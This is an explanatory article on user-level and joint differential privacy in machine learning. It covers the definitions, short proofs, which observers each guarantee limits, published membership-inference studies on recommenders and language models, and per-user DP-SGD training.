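# User-level and joint differential privacy in machine learning

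## What do user-level and joint differential privacy each promise?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition on algorithms that compute with personal data. Roughly, an algorithm satisfies it if changing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any output. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the standard definition in 2006. According to *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017), the idea grew out of an attack by Dinur and Nissim, who showed that someone who collects enough approximate statistics about a dataset can reconstruct almost all of it. Making each answer slightly inaccurate therefore doesn't protect the data by itself. A trained machine-learning model is also a statistic of people's data, so the same worry applies to it.

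The maker of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word could train one model on everybody's messages and send it to every phone, or fit a slightly different model for each person. Either way, someone who examines the models might work out what a particular person typed. With user-level DP, the guarantee covers everything that person typed, not just a single message. Under joint DP, the guarantee holds against someone who can see every model except the one on that person's own phone.

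The two terms describe different properties, and one system can have both. In practice, the important comparison is between a user-level guarantee that covers every output (full DP) and one that leaves out the user's own output (joint DP). Both assume that the curator, the party that holds the raw data and runs the algorithm, is honest.

### The basic inequality

Let M be a randomised algorithm and D a dataset. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one unit of data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outputs,

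Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices, so the guarantee holds wherever the data came from. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so neither dataset can make an outcome much more likely than the other does.

The parameter ε limits by what factor one unit of data can change the probability of an outcome. At ε = 0.1, one unit can make an outcome up to about 10.5 per cent more likely, and at ε = ln 2, up to twice as likely. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) had in mind values such as 0.01, 0.1, ln 2 and ln 3, and regarded the choice among them as a social question.

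The parameter δ is a small additive allowance, but even a tiny δ can permit a serious breach of privacy. Suppose an algorithm picks one person at random out of a million and publishes all of that person's data. Changing one person's data changes the output distribution by at most one in a million, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Vadhan treats δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure and requires it to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of people. The guarantee is called pure DP when δ is zero and approximate DP otherwise.

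(The inequality has to cover sets of outputs because of δ. Suppose an algorithm prints the whole dataset next to a random serial number drawn from 1/δ possibilities. Each exact printout then has probability at most δ, so a check of one output at a time would find nothing wrong.)

Researchers define neighbours in two ways. In one, D′ replaces a unit of D with another, so the size of the dataset stays fixed and public. In the other, D′ adds or removes a unit, which also hides whether a person took part. The choice matters little because a replacement is one removal and one addition, so distances differ by at most a factor of two. Replacement is more convenient for joint DP because the list of people who receive outputs stays the same.

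Differential privacy (DP) does not stop an observer from learning general facts and applying them to a person. If a study finds that smoking correlates with lung cancer, anyone who knows that a certain man smokes will revise their view of his health. DP allows this because the study would have found the same thing without his data. As Vadhan points out, DP does rule out any analysis whose purpose is to act on a specific individual in the dataset, such as finding a candidate for a drug trial. Training a personalised model is such an analysis, and joint DP is a way to allow it.

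### Post-processing, composition and noise

*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists post-processing, composition and group privacy among the definition's inherent properties. Most proofs in the field use them.

Post-processing means that no computation on a private output can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the raw data again. If f is a fixed function, then f(M(D)) lands in a set T exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outputs that f maps into T, and the DP inequality already holds for that set. A randomised f is an average over fixed functions, so the guarantee holds for it too.

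Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss from several computations on the same data. An (ε₁, δ₁)-DP algorithm and an (ε₂, δ₂)-DP algorithm together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-DP, and k algorithms that are each (ε, δ)-DP satisfy (kε, kδ)-DP. This bound is loose for large k, because some outputs are evidence for D and others for D′, and they partly cancel. Vadhan proves that if k is below 1/ε², the total ε can instead grow like ε · √(k log(1/δ′)), with an extra δ′ added to the total δ. Training a model takes thousands of steps over the same data, so the difference between k and √k is large.

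The usual way to obtain a private output in the first place is to add noise. Let q be the quantity to publish, possibly a long vector, and let Δ be its sensitivity: the greatest distance that q can move when one unit of data changes. The Gaussian mechanism publishes q plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Putting together two facts that Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning*, state gives (ε, δ)-DP for every δ above zero, with

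ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ) · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

Suppose 10,000 people each hold a number between −1 and 1, and the curator wants to publish the average. Replacing one person's number changes the average by at most Δ = 0.0002. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives σ of about 5.35 Δ, or roughly 0.001, which is too little noise for most people to notice. With only 100 people, Δ is 0.02 and σ is about 0.11. The noise has to hide one person's contribution to the average, and that contribution is smaller in a larger group, so the curator can add less noise.

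Gaussian noise cannot give pure DP, because far out in the tail of a normal distribution a small shift changes the density by an unbounded factor. The guarantee therefore needs a nonzero δ to cover those rare cases. Laplace noise can give pure DP because its density falls off more slowly. For a single number it is also smaller than Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 Δ at ε = 1. For long vectors, Gaussian noise is smaller. If one person can change each of d coordinates by the same amount, Laplace noise must grow in proportion to d, but Gaussian noise only in proportion to √d. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the Gaussian mechanism adds less noise once there are fifteen or more coordinates, and machine-learning models have far more than that.

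### One record or one person

The definition so far refers to "one unit of data" without specifying the unit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines the *unit of privacy* as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets". This choice is easy to overlook because the inequality looks the same whichever unit a designer picks.

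Dwork and colleagues compared the two main options, event-level and user-level privacy, while studying systems that publish statistics continually. Event-level privacy, more generally called record-level privacy, hides the presence or absence of any single visit. This was enough for their example of a website where people could check whether their symptoms suggested H1N1 flu, because a visitor would use it about once. But people return to a search engine thousands of times, and hiding one query does little for someone whose whole history is revealing. For such services, they asked what a system could publish under user-level privacy, which requires its outputs to be almost equally likely with or without a person's entire history, however many visits it contains and however these are interleaved with other people's.

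Formally, they modelled the data as a stream of symbols. Two streams are neighbours at the user level if changing any number of occurrences of a symbol x to another symbol x′ turns one stream into the other. At the event level, at most one occurrence may change. Their slightly earlier work on pan-privacy, which protects an algorithm's internal memory as well as its output, already had user-level guarantees. Later papers, such as Dong, Luo and Yi's *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy*, credit both models to the continual-observation paper and call the user-level one much stronger.

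How much stronger user-level privacy is than record-level privacy depends on how many records a person has. Group privacy gives a rough conversion: an algorithm that is (ε, δ)-DP for one record is (kε, k·e^{kε}·δ)-DP for k records. Suppose a keyboard model has a record-level guarantee that looks strong, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and a user has typed 200 messages. For all of that user's messages together, the conversion gives ε = 20, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The additive term is also far above 1, so the converted guarantee is meaningless because every algorithm satisfies it.

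A designer who wants user-level privacy does better to measure sensitivity per user from the start. If each of the 10,000 people now holds 200 numbers, the curator averages two million of them. Replacing one number moves the average by at most one millionth, while replacing everything one person contributed moves it by up to 0.0002, which is 200 times as far. The Gaussian formula is unchanged, so σ also grows by a factor of 200, to the 0.001 of the earlier example. The noise needed for the stronger guarantee is tolerable here because there are many people. Extra records from the same people would not have helped to hide any of them.

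### Which outputs the observer sees

Joint DP comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules can lead self-interested people to good outcomes. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2013) considers a proxy that collects each player's private "type" (roughly, what that player wants) and suggests an action to each. Players can ignore the suggestion or choose not to use the proxy. For example, drivers tell a navigation app where they are going, and the app suggests routes that work well given everyone else's.

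Such a proxy needs some kind of stability. In one example from the paper, each person in a crowd must go to the beach or the mountains. Everyone likes company, and each person prefers one of the two places. Suppose the proxy perversely sends everyone to the place the minority prefers. If mountain lovers are just in the majority, everyone goes to the beach, but any one mountain lover can send the entire crowd to the mountains by withdrawing. Although one person's presence at the beach matters little to the others, a single report changes where everyone goes. DP prevents a single report from having this much influence.

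But full DP is too restrictive, because it would make the suggestion a player receives nearly independent of that player's own type. As Roth (2014) explains in *Private Equilibrium Computation Yields Truthful Mediators (Part 1)*, such a suggestion can be good only if the player's type hardly affects what is good for them. Under full DP with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a driver who asks the navigation app for a route to the airport could be at most 10.5 per cent more likely to get one than if she had asked for the stadium.

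Kearns and colleagues therefore dropped the player's own suggestion from the condition and kept everyone else's. Let there be t users, where user i contributes the data Sᵢ and receives the i-th output. Write M₋ᵢ(D) for the list of outputs that all the users other than i receive. M satisfies (ε, δ)-joint DP if, for every user i, every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in Sᵢ, and every set E of possible lists of the other t − 1 outputs,

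Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Under joint differential privacy, a player's own outcome can depend "in an arbitrary way" on that player's own report (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, 2015).

The word "joint" refers to the other users' outputs taken together. Suppose user 1 holds a secret bit. The algorithm gives user 2 a random bit, and gives user 3 the same bit if the secret is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. Each of them alone sees a fair coin flip, but together they can learn the secret by comparing their bits. This algorithm fails joint DP but passes one-observer DP, a weaker condition that considers each other user's output separately. Joint DP protects user i even if all the other users collude, provided user i does not make their own output public.

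The main theorem of the 2013 paper by Kearns and colleagues is about incentives, with secrecy as a by-product. It assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and a proxy whose suggestions form an equilibrium up to an error α, meaning that no player can gain more than α by departing from them. If the proxy is also (ε, δ)-joint DP, then joining it and following its advice is an equilibrium up to an error of ε + δ + α, because a player who stays away can barely change what the others are told to do and so has little to gain. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2014) remark in the conference version of *Mechanism Design in Large Games* that an earlier definition from research on database queries is an instance of joint DP. That definition protects one analyst's queries from all the other analysts.

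### How the choices combine

In the original games each player submits a single type, so the difference between a record and a user does not come up. In machine learning it does, and the unit and the observer vary independently:

| | Observer sees every output (full DP) | Observer sees every output but the owner's (joint DP) |
|---|---|---|
| **One record changes** | Record-level full DP: all outputs together stay almost equally likely | Record-level joint DP: the other users' outputs together stay almost equally likely |
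| **All of one user's records change** | User-level full DP: all outputs together stay almost equally likely | User-level joint DP: the other users' outputs together stay almost equally likely |

Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022) study the bottom right cell in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, where they call it "user-level (joint) differential privacy". Aliakbarpour and colleagues study the same cell. In their setting, each person contributes a whole dataset, moving to a neighbouring input replaces all of one person's data, and the privacy condition applies to everyone else's models. The top right cell is also coherent as long as every record has an owner, because otherwise we can't tell which output to leave out.

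In all four cells, δ can be zero or positive, and a positive δ gives approximate DP. This choice is easy to confuse with the choice of observer, because the literature describes both approximate DP and joint DP as relaxations of DP. Approximate DP allows a tiny probability of failure on the outputs it covers, whereas joint DP leaves a user's own output out of the guarantee for that user's data. An algorithm with (0.1, 0)-joint DP therefore has no allowance for failure, but may still give a user a verbatim copy of that user's data.

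### Three short proofs

Full DP implies joint DP with the same privacy unit, ε and δ. For any user i, deleting the i-th entry from the list of outputs leaves M₋ᵢ(D). Deletion is post-processing, so the full DP inequality also holds for M₋ᵢ(D).

Joint DP does not imply full DP. Let M return each user's own data, so that user i receives Sᵢ. If Sᵢ changes, nobody else's output changes, so M satisfies joint DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest possible guarantee. But the event that user i's output equals Sᵢ has probability 1 under D and probability 0 under a neighbour D′ where user i holds different data. Full DP would therefore require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which holds only if δ = 1, the weakest possible guarantee, whatever the value of ε.

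A sensible system can behave in the same way as that algorithm. If every phone trains a model on its own user's messages and never communicates, no user's data affects any other user's model. This is why Bietti and colleagues can call purely local learning perfectly private, even though each local model may have memorised its owner's messages. However, nobody benefits from anybody else's data, and most of the work on joint DP is an attempt to recover some of that benefit.

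Without personalisation, if there are at least two users and all of them receive the same model W, joint DP for the algorithm is ordinary DP for W. To prove this, let i be any user and j any other user. User j's output is W, so for every set F of possible models, the event that W lies in F is an event about the outputs of users other than i. Joint DP bounds how much the probability of this event can change when Sᵢ changes, and that bound is the DP inequality for W. Since i was arbitrary, the inequality holds for every user. The argument fails with only one user because there are no other outputs, so joint DP imposes no constraint.

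If a company ships the same keyboard model to all its customers and describes the training as jointly private, it is therefore implicitly claiming full DP for that model. The same proof applies to any component that at least two users receive, such as the common parameters of a partly personalised model. Billboard algorithms, the usual way to achieve joint DP, publish such a component. The two guarantees can differ only for outputs that just one user receives.

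## Who can and cannot learn about a user under each guarantee?

Whether that difference matters depends on who gets to see those outputs. The table separates four kinds of observer.

| Observer | User-level full DP | User-level joint DP |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who holds a published model or other people's outputs | Limited by ε and δ | Limited by ε and δ, if nothing the outsider sees depends on the user's own output |
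| All the other users pooling their outputs, fake accounts included | Limited by ε and δ | Limited by ε and δ |
| Anyone who sees the user's own output, such as the platform, an advertiser or a friend | Limited by ε and δ | No limit |
| The curator | No limit | No limit |

"Limited" means that ε and δ cap how much the observer can learn because the algorithm used this person's data. Under both guarantees, anyone can still learn general facts and apply them to the person, as in the smoking example.

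### From ε to a limit on attacks

In a membership inference attack, an attacker looks at an algorithm's output and guesses whether the algorithm's input included a particular person's data. The true-positive rate is how often the attacker guesses yes when the data was included, and the false-positive rate is how often the attacker guesses yes when it wasn't.

However elaborate the attack, there is some set E of outputs on which the attacker says yes. Let D be a dataset with the person's data and D′ a neighbour without it. The true-positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ E], the false-positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ E], and the DP inequality becomes

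true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

A randomized attacker chooses among several such sets at random, and averaging over them preserves the bound. Under joint DP, the same argument works with M₋ᵢ in place of M, so the bound applies to an attacker who sees every output except user i's. The bound holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, and even if the attacker already knows everyone else's data.

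At ε = 1 and negligible δ, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can correctly identify at most about 2.7 per cent of the people whose data was used in training. If 1,000 people out of a million contributed to a model, the attacker could expect to flag at most 27 of them, along with about 10,000 people who did not contribute, so being flagged would not be good evidence that someone had contributed.

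At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at the same false-positive rate the limit on the attacker's true-positive rate is far above 100 per cent and rules out nothing. Applying the DP inequality to the attacker's "no" answers gives a second limit, but it is 99.97 per cent. The first limit becomes informative only when the false-positive rate is below about one in 3,000. This doesn't mean that a successful attack exists, because the limits cover the worst possible dataset and the best possible attacker, and real attackers may do much worse.

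### Outsiders

Many websites publish a list of related items next to each product ("customers who bought this also bought..."). *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that outsiders could use changes in these lists to infer what one person had acquired, even though each list combines the behaviour of thousands of people. The attacker starts with some items the target is known to have, perhaps from public reviews, and watches the lists for those items. If the same new item appears or climbs in many of them at once, the attacker infers that the target has just acquired it.

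They tried this for four months on three active users of LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, starting from 200 known books per user. They made 58 inferences per user at 50 per cent accuracy with a loose threshold, or 6 at 90 per cent accuracy with a stricter one. On a recommender they built from Netflix ratings, they could infer 4.5 per cent of the transactions of sufficiently active users at 90 per cent accuracy. Obscure items were the easiest to infer because a single purchase affects their lists the most.

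This is different from predicting someone's taste. Calandrino and colleagues also attacked Hunch, a site that asked its users personal questions and published how the answers correlated. Their attack recovered about 74 per cent of simulated users' hidden answers, compared with 34 per cent for a predictor that used the same statistics. The comparison favours the attack because they drew the simulated answers at random, which left the predictor no personal pattern to use. The attack fails if the target is not in the data, even if many similar people are, so it relies on the kind of influence that DP limits. But since the attacker compares lists from different days, the guarantee has to cover the whole sequence, and a small ε for each day's lists is not enough.

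A trained model gives outsiders similar opportunities. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next moments of a brain recording, using recordings from 20 people, each cut into 14,881 overlapping windows. Their attacker could query the model but not inspect it. They trained 64 "shadow" models, each on a random half of a pool of 40 people made up of the 20 members and 20 non-members. For each window, they recorded the shadow models' prediction errors with and without its owner in the training data. They scored the window by comparing the target model's error with both sets of errors, then scored each person by multiplying the scores of all their windows.

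This attack detected 7.41 per cent of the members' windows at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent when used against the forecasting network N-HiTS. When Johansson and colleagues combined each person's windows, they identified all 20 members with no false positives in each of five runs. Someone who checked only the record-level figure of 7.41 per cent would badly underestimate the risk. Even that figure partly reflects whether the person was in the training set, rather than just the individual window, because every non-member window came from someone with no data in the set.

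Twenty people is a very small training population, and with no false alarms among 20 non-members, the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent. The attack also weakened as the number of people grew. Its best version found 53 per cent of users with household electricity data, and 35 per cent with an older type of network trained on the brain recordings. When the shadow models could not include the target's own data, the attack found at most 22 per cent. It is a strong assumption that the attacker already has the target's recordings, but DP is supposed to hold against such attackers too.

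Johansson and colleagues also tested a defence on the electricity data, limiting the influence of each training step and adding noise to it. At the highest noise level, the success rate of their strongest record-level attack fell from 7.12 to 3.26 per cent, again at 0.1 per cent false positives, while the model's average error rose by about a fifth. They did not repeat the user-level attack on these models, so the experiment does not show how much the noise would have protected a person's data as a whole.

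For language models, an attacker may need much less. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) considers models that a company has fine-tuned on its users' text. The attacker can query the model and has a few samples of the target's writing, which need not come from the training data. On some datasets the attack was almost perfect. People were most exposed if they were outliers, if their texts shared a recognisable feature, or if they had supplied a large part of the data. Training with example-level DP helped only partly, as expected from group privacy.

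If everyone receives the same model, full and joint DP are the same condition, so they protect equally well against these outsiders. If outputs are personalised, the joint DP inequality limits what the other users' outputs reveal about user i, whoever reads them. A thief who steals every personalised model except user i's can learn no more about user i than the other users could by pooling theirs. People often describe joint DP too narrowly, as protection against other users only. For example, *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (Laro, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states that it "only works to protect one user's personal data from leakage to other users".

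*Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026) considers algorithms that learn by trial and error from a sequence of users. Its version of joint DP explicitly includes the final policy, the rule the algorithm has learned for choosing actions, among the protected outputs. The guarantee therefore also holds against someone who downloads the policy but has never used the service.

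However, joint DP protects user i from an outsider only if nothing the outsider sees depends on user i's own output. Suppose a company fits a jointly private model for each customer and then publishes the average of all the models. The average includes user i's model, so joint DP gives user i no protection against people who see the average. The algorithm that returns each user's own data is an extreme case. If the data are numbers, the average of its outputs is the exact average of the data, and anyone who knows all the other numbers can calculate user i's. Usage statistics have the same problem, since a count of how often a service recommended each film includes its recommendations to user i.

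### Other users and fake accounts

Besides comparing what they received, other users can choose what data to feed into the system. Calandrino and colleagues describe such an attack on recommenders that find the k people most similar to a user and suggest what those people bought. The attacker knows a few of the target's purchases (about eight are enough in a dataset of several hundred thousand people) and creates k fake accounts with exactly those purchases. The nearest neighbours of each fake account are then very probably the other k − 1 fake accounts and the target. If so, any new item the recommender suggests to a fake account must be one the target bought.

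Joint DP with a small ε prevents this no matter how many accounts the attacker creates. The inequality covers the recommendations to all the fake accounts together, and it holds for every dataset, including one the attacker has filled with fakes. Suppose a book about a rare disease would almost never appear in those recommendations if the target had not bought it. At ε = 1, the purchase can multiply the book's probability of appearing by at most 2.7, plus δ, so the book will still almost never appear.

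One-observer DP does not give this protection because its guarantee applies to each account separately. Aliakbarpour and colleagues recommend it for settings where a realistic attacker sees the outputs of only a few people. A service with free registration does not qualify, because one person can open as many accounts as they like.

The fake-account attack becomes stronger if the attacker can edit the fake histories after seeing the recommendations, as some sites allow. The joint DP inequality in the previous section applies only when everyone's data is fixed in advance, so the designer of an interactive service has to prove a version that also covers data chosen in response to earlier outputs.

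Recommenders built on large language models have created another way for one user's data to affect another user's output. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, distinguishes between data in a model's training set and data that the system puts in the prompt when making a recommendation. Researchers have attacked both. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) targeted the training set. They trained a reference model by distillation (teaching one model to imitate another) and used signals such as its confidence and loss to train an attack model. On four recommendation datasets, this worked significantly better than attacks with shadow models. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks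 that test whether a victim's history is among the examples in a recommender's prompt. They concluded from tests on open models that the threat is realistic.

A privacy claim for such a system has to cover both training and how the system builds prompts. Even if the model satisfies DP with a small ε, the system can leak one customer's history by pasting it into the prompt that produces another customer's recommendations. Joint DP allows a prompt that contains only the recipient's own history.

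### People who see the user's own output

A user can lose joint DP's protection by disclosing her own output, even without meaning to. She might forward a recommendation to a friend, or install a browser extension that can read the page. A driver who follows a suggested route reveals part of it to anyone who sees her car.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an ordinary personalised output can reveal. It used 435,314 ads that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen and donated through a browser extension. A language model described each ad, guessed the user's attributes from each browsing session, and then combined its notes into one profile per user. It got the gender right for 75 to 76 per cent of users, the preferred party for 40 to 42 per cent, and the age bracket (out of seven) for about 41 per cent. Random guesses weighted by official population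 figures were right for about 50, 20 and 15 per cent, respectively.

The gender result is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the more common gender would have been right for about 64 per cent of the volunteers. For income, the model did little better than chance at naming the exact bracket. Chen and colleagues did not test a private system, so no guarantee failed. But a jointly private system could fit its ads to each user's data just as closely, and an extension that reads the page could build the same profiles from them.

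### A platform that must record what it showed

Some companies have to look at the user's own output. Laro and colleagues at Apple consider platforms that charge an advertiser or pay an artist each time they show an ad or play a song. The usual way to publish statistics privately is to add noise to the counts, but they say the law does not permit this when payments depend on the counts. So the platform must record exactly which item each phone showed. If the choice of item depends on the user's age, location or past behaviour, the record reveals something about them, even if that data never leaves the phone.

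Joint DP doesn't help here because its guarantee doesn't cover the output that the platform sees. Laro and colleagues reject it for this reason, but they also cite a proof that a system which hides even the current choice must keep losing reward at a steady rate.

This solution adds noise to the choice of ad instead of the count. The server scores the available ads without personal data and sends the phone a shortlist. The phone rescores the shortlist using the personal data and picks an ad at random, with odds that favour the best match. It reports its pick truthfully, so the platform gets exact counts, but the platform cannot be sure that any particular ad was the best match for the person who saw it.

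The simplest way to pick an ad is randomised response. It goes back to a 1965 survey method in which a coin toss decides whether people answer a sensitive question truthfully. If the number of candidates is a, the phone shows the best match with probability e^ε/(a − 1 + e^ε) and each of the others with probability 1/(a − 1 + e^ε). Every ad has one of these two probabilities whatever the personal data are, and their ratio is e^ε, so the choice satisfies full DP with δ = 0, even against the platform.

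With ten candidate ads and ε = 1, the phone shows the best match with probability 0.23 and each other ad with probability 0.085, so the personalisation is barely worth having. At ε = 5, these probabilities are 0.94 and 0.0064. The recommendations are good because the phone nearly always shows the best match, but for the same reason, a platform that sees which ad was shown can usually infer the best match. Suppose one of the ads is for a debt adviser. At ε = 1, the phone is 2.7 times as likely to show that ad if it is the best match as if it is not. At ε = 5, it is 148 times as likely.

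A shorter list raises the probability of choosing the best match, to 0.58 with three candidates at ε = 1, but the server may already have discarded the ad that best fits the personal data. In one of the tests at ε = 5, results were best when the server sent every ad that scored at least about a fifth as high as its top-scoring ad.

Laro and colleagues ran simulations with public advertising logs from Alibaba and about 750,000 search-ad auctions from Apple. At ε = 1, randomised response and an alternative that adds noise to the scores both did worse than a system that used no personal data. At ε = 5, randomised response did much better than that system and came close to full personalisation. The Apple simulations used clicks predicted by the same model that had ranked the ads, which probably makes personalisation look better than it is.

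These values of ε apply to a single choice. If a phone picks 20 ads using the same personal data, simple composition gives a total ε of 20 when each choice has ε = 1 and 100 when each has ε = 5, so the user-level guarantee becomes very weak. Laro and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could shuffle the reports from many phones before the platform sees them. The platform would still know exactly how often each ad appeared, but not on whose phone. This would lower the effective ε, though they don't measure by how much, and users would have to trust the intermediary to shuffle the reports.

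The price of an ad can also leak information. In the auctions studied, the price depends on the predicted clicks for the runner-up, which are made using personal data. The method therefore calculates prices without personal data, which raised the platform's revenue at the advertisers' expense in the simulations. It does not protect clicks. This is a serious gap because many advertisers pay per click, and the platform would then need an exact record of clicks too.

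### The curator

Since both guarantees assume an honest curator, neither protects against a dishonest employee or a hacker with access to the raw data. Local DP removes the need for this trust by randomising each person's data before it leaves their device, as Apple's researchers do with the choice of ad, but it requires much more noise. In the earlier example, a curator could publish the average of 10,000 numbers between −1 and 1 with noise of about 0.001, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Without a curator, each person has to add noise to their own number, which can change by 2, and the same formula gives noise of about 10.7 per person. Averaging over 10,000 people reduces this to about 0.107, which is 100 times as much as with a trusted curator. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (Lu, Gajane and colleagues, 2026) describes shuffling as a compromise that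 requires less trust than a central curator and reduces performance less than local DP.

Aliakbarpour and colleagues mention another option, secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets people compute a result together without showing each other their data. It can typically replace the curator without adding noise, though it usually requires considerably more computation and communication. It hides only the inputs, and the outputs can reveal as much as before, so they still have to satisfy full or joint DP.

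## How is a model trained so that it can be released with user-level privacy?

If everyone receives the same model, joint DP is no easier to satisfy than full DP, so the training itself has to protect each person's data. Most private training uses DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Ordinary SGD takes a small random batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which the model's error on that record grows fastest. It then moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the sum of these gradients. DP-SGD also shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before taking the step. Standard DP-SGD treats each record separately, so it protects single records.

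### Why a record-level guarantee falls short

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) points out that a user's texts tend to share vocabulary, habits of language and contexts. An attacker may therefore be able to tell that a model was trained on the user's texts, even if no single text stands out.

People also contribute very different amounts of data. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a public collection of emails by employees of the energy company Enron. In its training data, the median sender had 2 emails and the average was 13.2, but one sender had 5,049. The same record-level ε therefore gives these senders quite different levels of protection.

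Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023), in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*, give a slightly sharper form of the earlier group-privacy conversion, with these parameters for k records:

ε′ = kε and δ′ = δ · (e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At a record-level ε of 0.5, a sender with two emails still has a strong guarantee of ε = 1. For a sender with 100 emails, ε is 50 and δ grows by a factor of about 8 × 10²¹, so the converted guarantee is as meaningless as in the earlier keyboard example.

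A developer can start from a user-level target and use the conversion above to set the record-level parameters. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, describes capping each user at b records and then running a record-level algorithm with ε/b and δ/b. With a cap of 100 and a target of ε = 1, the record-level ε has to be 0.01, and the noise grows roughly a hundredfold. Dividing δ by b does not reduce it enough. With the same cap, the formula above gives a user-level δ about 1.7 times the target at ε = 1 and about 360 times the target at ε = 8. The guide also warns that common software for private training supports only record-level DP. A developer who uses it unmodified gets that weaker guarantee.

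### Clipping and adding noise per user

It is more direct to make the user the unit at every step of training. Let N be the number of users. In the version that Charles and colleagues use, each step goes as follows:

1. Pick each user at random with probability q, which gives M = qN users on average.
2. For each of these users, take up to G of their records and average the gradients, which gives one vector per user.
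3. Clip the vector: if it is longer than a fixed norm C, scale it down to length C.
4. Add up the clipped vectors, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by M.
5. Move the model's parameters a small distance against the result.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one person changes the sum by at most C, whether that person wrote two emails or 5,049. The algorithm divides the sum by the expected number of users because the actual number depends on who is in the data.

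The noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation σC/M. With C = 1 and σ = 1, this is 0.01 for 100 users per step and 0.0001 for 10,000. If q and σ stay fixed, M grows in proportion to N, so doubling the number of users halves the noise.

However, the noise is added to every coordinate, so its total length grows with the number of parameters. For d parameters, the noise vector has a length of about √d · σC/M, while the averaged signal typically has length C at most. At σ = 1, a model with 350 million parameters and 4,096 users per step gets a noise vector about 4.6 times as long as the largest possible signal. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels over many steps. Large models still need many users per step to keep the noise small enough relative to the signal.

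A low clip norm C distorts the updates of users whose data differ from everyone else's, while a high one adds more noise for everyone. Charles and colleagues note that researchers often tune C on the private data itself, although doing so is not private. Researchers are also developing methods that adjust C during training, and *DP-LAC* (2026) proposes one for fine-tuning language models across many devices.

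Finally, the trainer adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Random sampling greatly reduces this loss, because a step reveals nothing about a user it did not pick. If a step picks 1 per cent of users and has ε = 1 for a user who takes part, a theorem that Ghazi and colleagues quote gives ε = ln(1 + 0.01 · (e − 1)), or about 0.017, for the step with sampling. Simple composition over 2,000 steps would still give a total of about 34. Accounting software gets a much smaller total by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of just its bound at each step. The final guarantee covers every intermediate version of the model as well as the last one.

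The privacy calculation is valid only if users are really sampled at random. For efficiency, Charles and colleagues instead shuffled the users and took them in order, as many experimenters do. They warn that shuffling can give worse privacy than the calculation assumes, and that nobody should report guarantees for sensitive data on this basis.

### Sampling records or sampling users

The procedure in the list above is called user sampling. When the curator has all the records in one data centre, an alternative called record sampling needs fewer changes to existing software. It keeps at most G records per user, pools them, and runs ordinary DP-SGD on the pool with enough noise for a user-level guarantee.

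Charles and colleagues showed that the group-privacy conversion, which had made record sampling look hopeless, greatly overstates the privacy loss of DP-SGD. The conversion allows for all of a user's records influencing the same step, which hardly ever happens. If a user has 10 records in the pool and each enters a batch with probability 1 per cent, about 90.4 per cent of batches contain none of them, 9.1 per cent contain one, and 0.4 per cent contain two or more. The researchers used this distribution directly to calculate the exact worst-case guarantee. In their calculations, the bound on privacy loss grew almost linearly with the cap on records per user, while the bound from the generic conversion grew exponentially and, at low noise, was not finite for larger caps.

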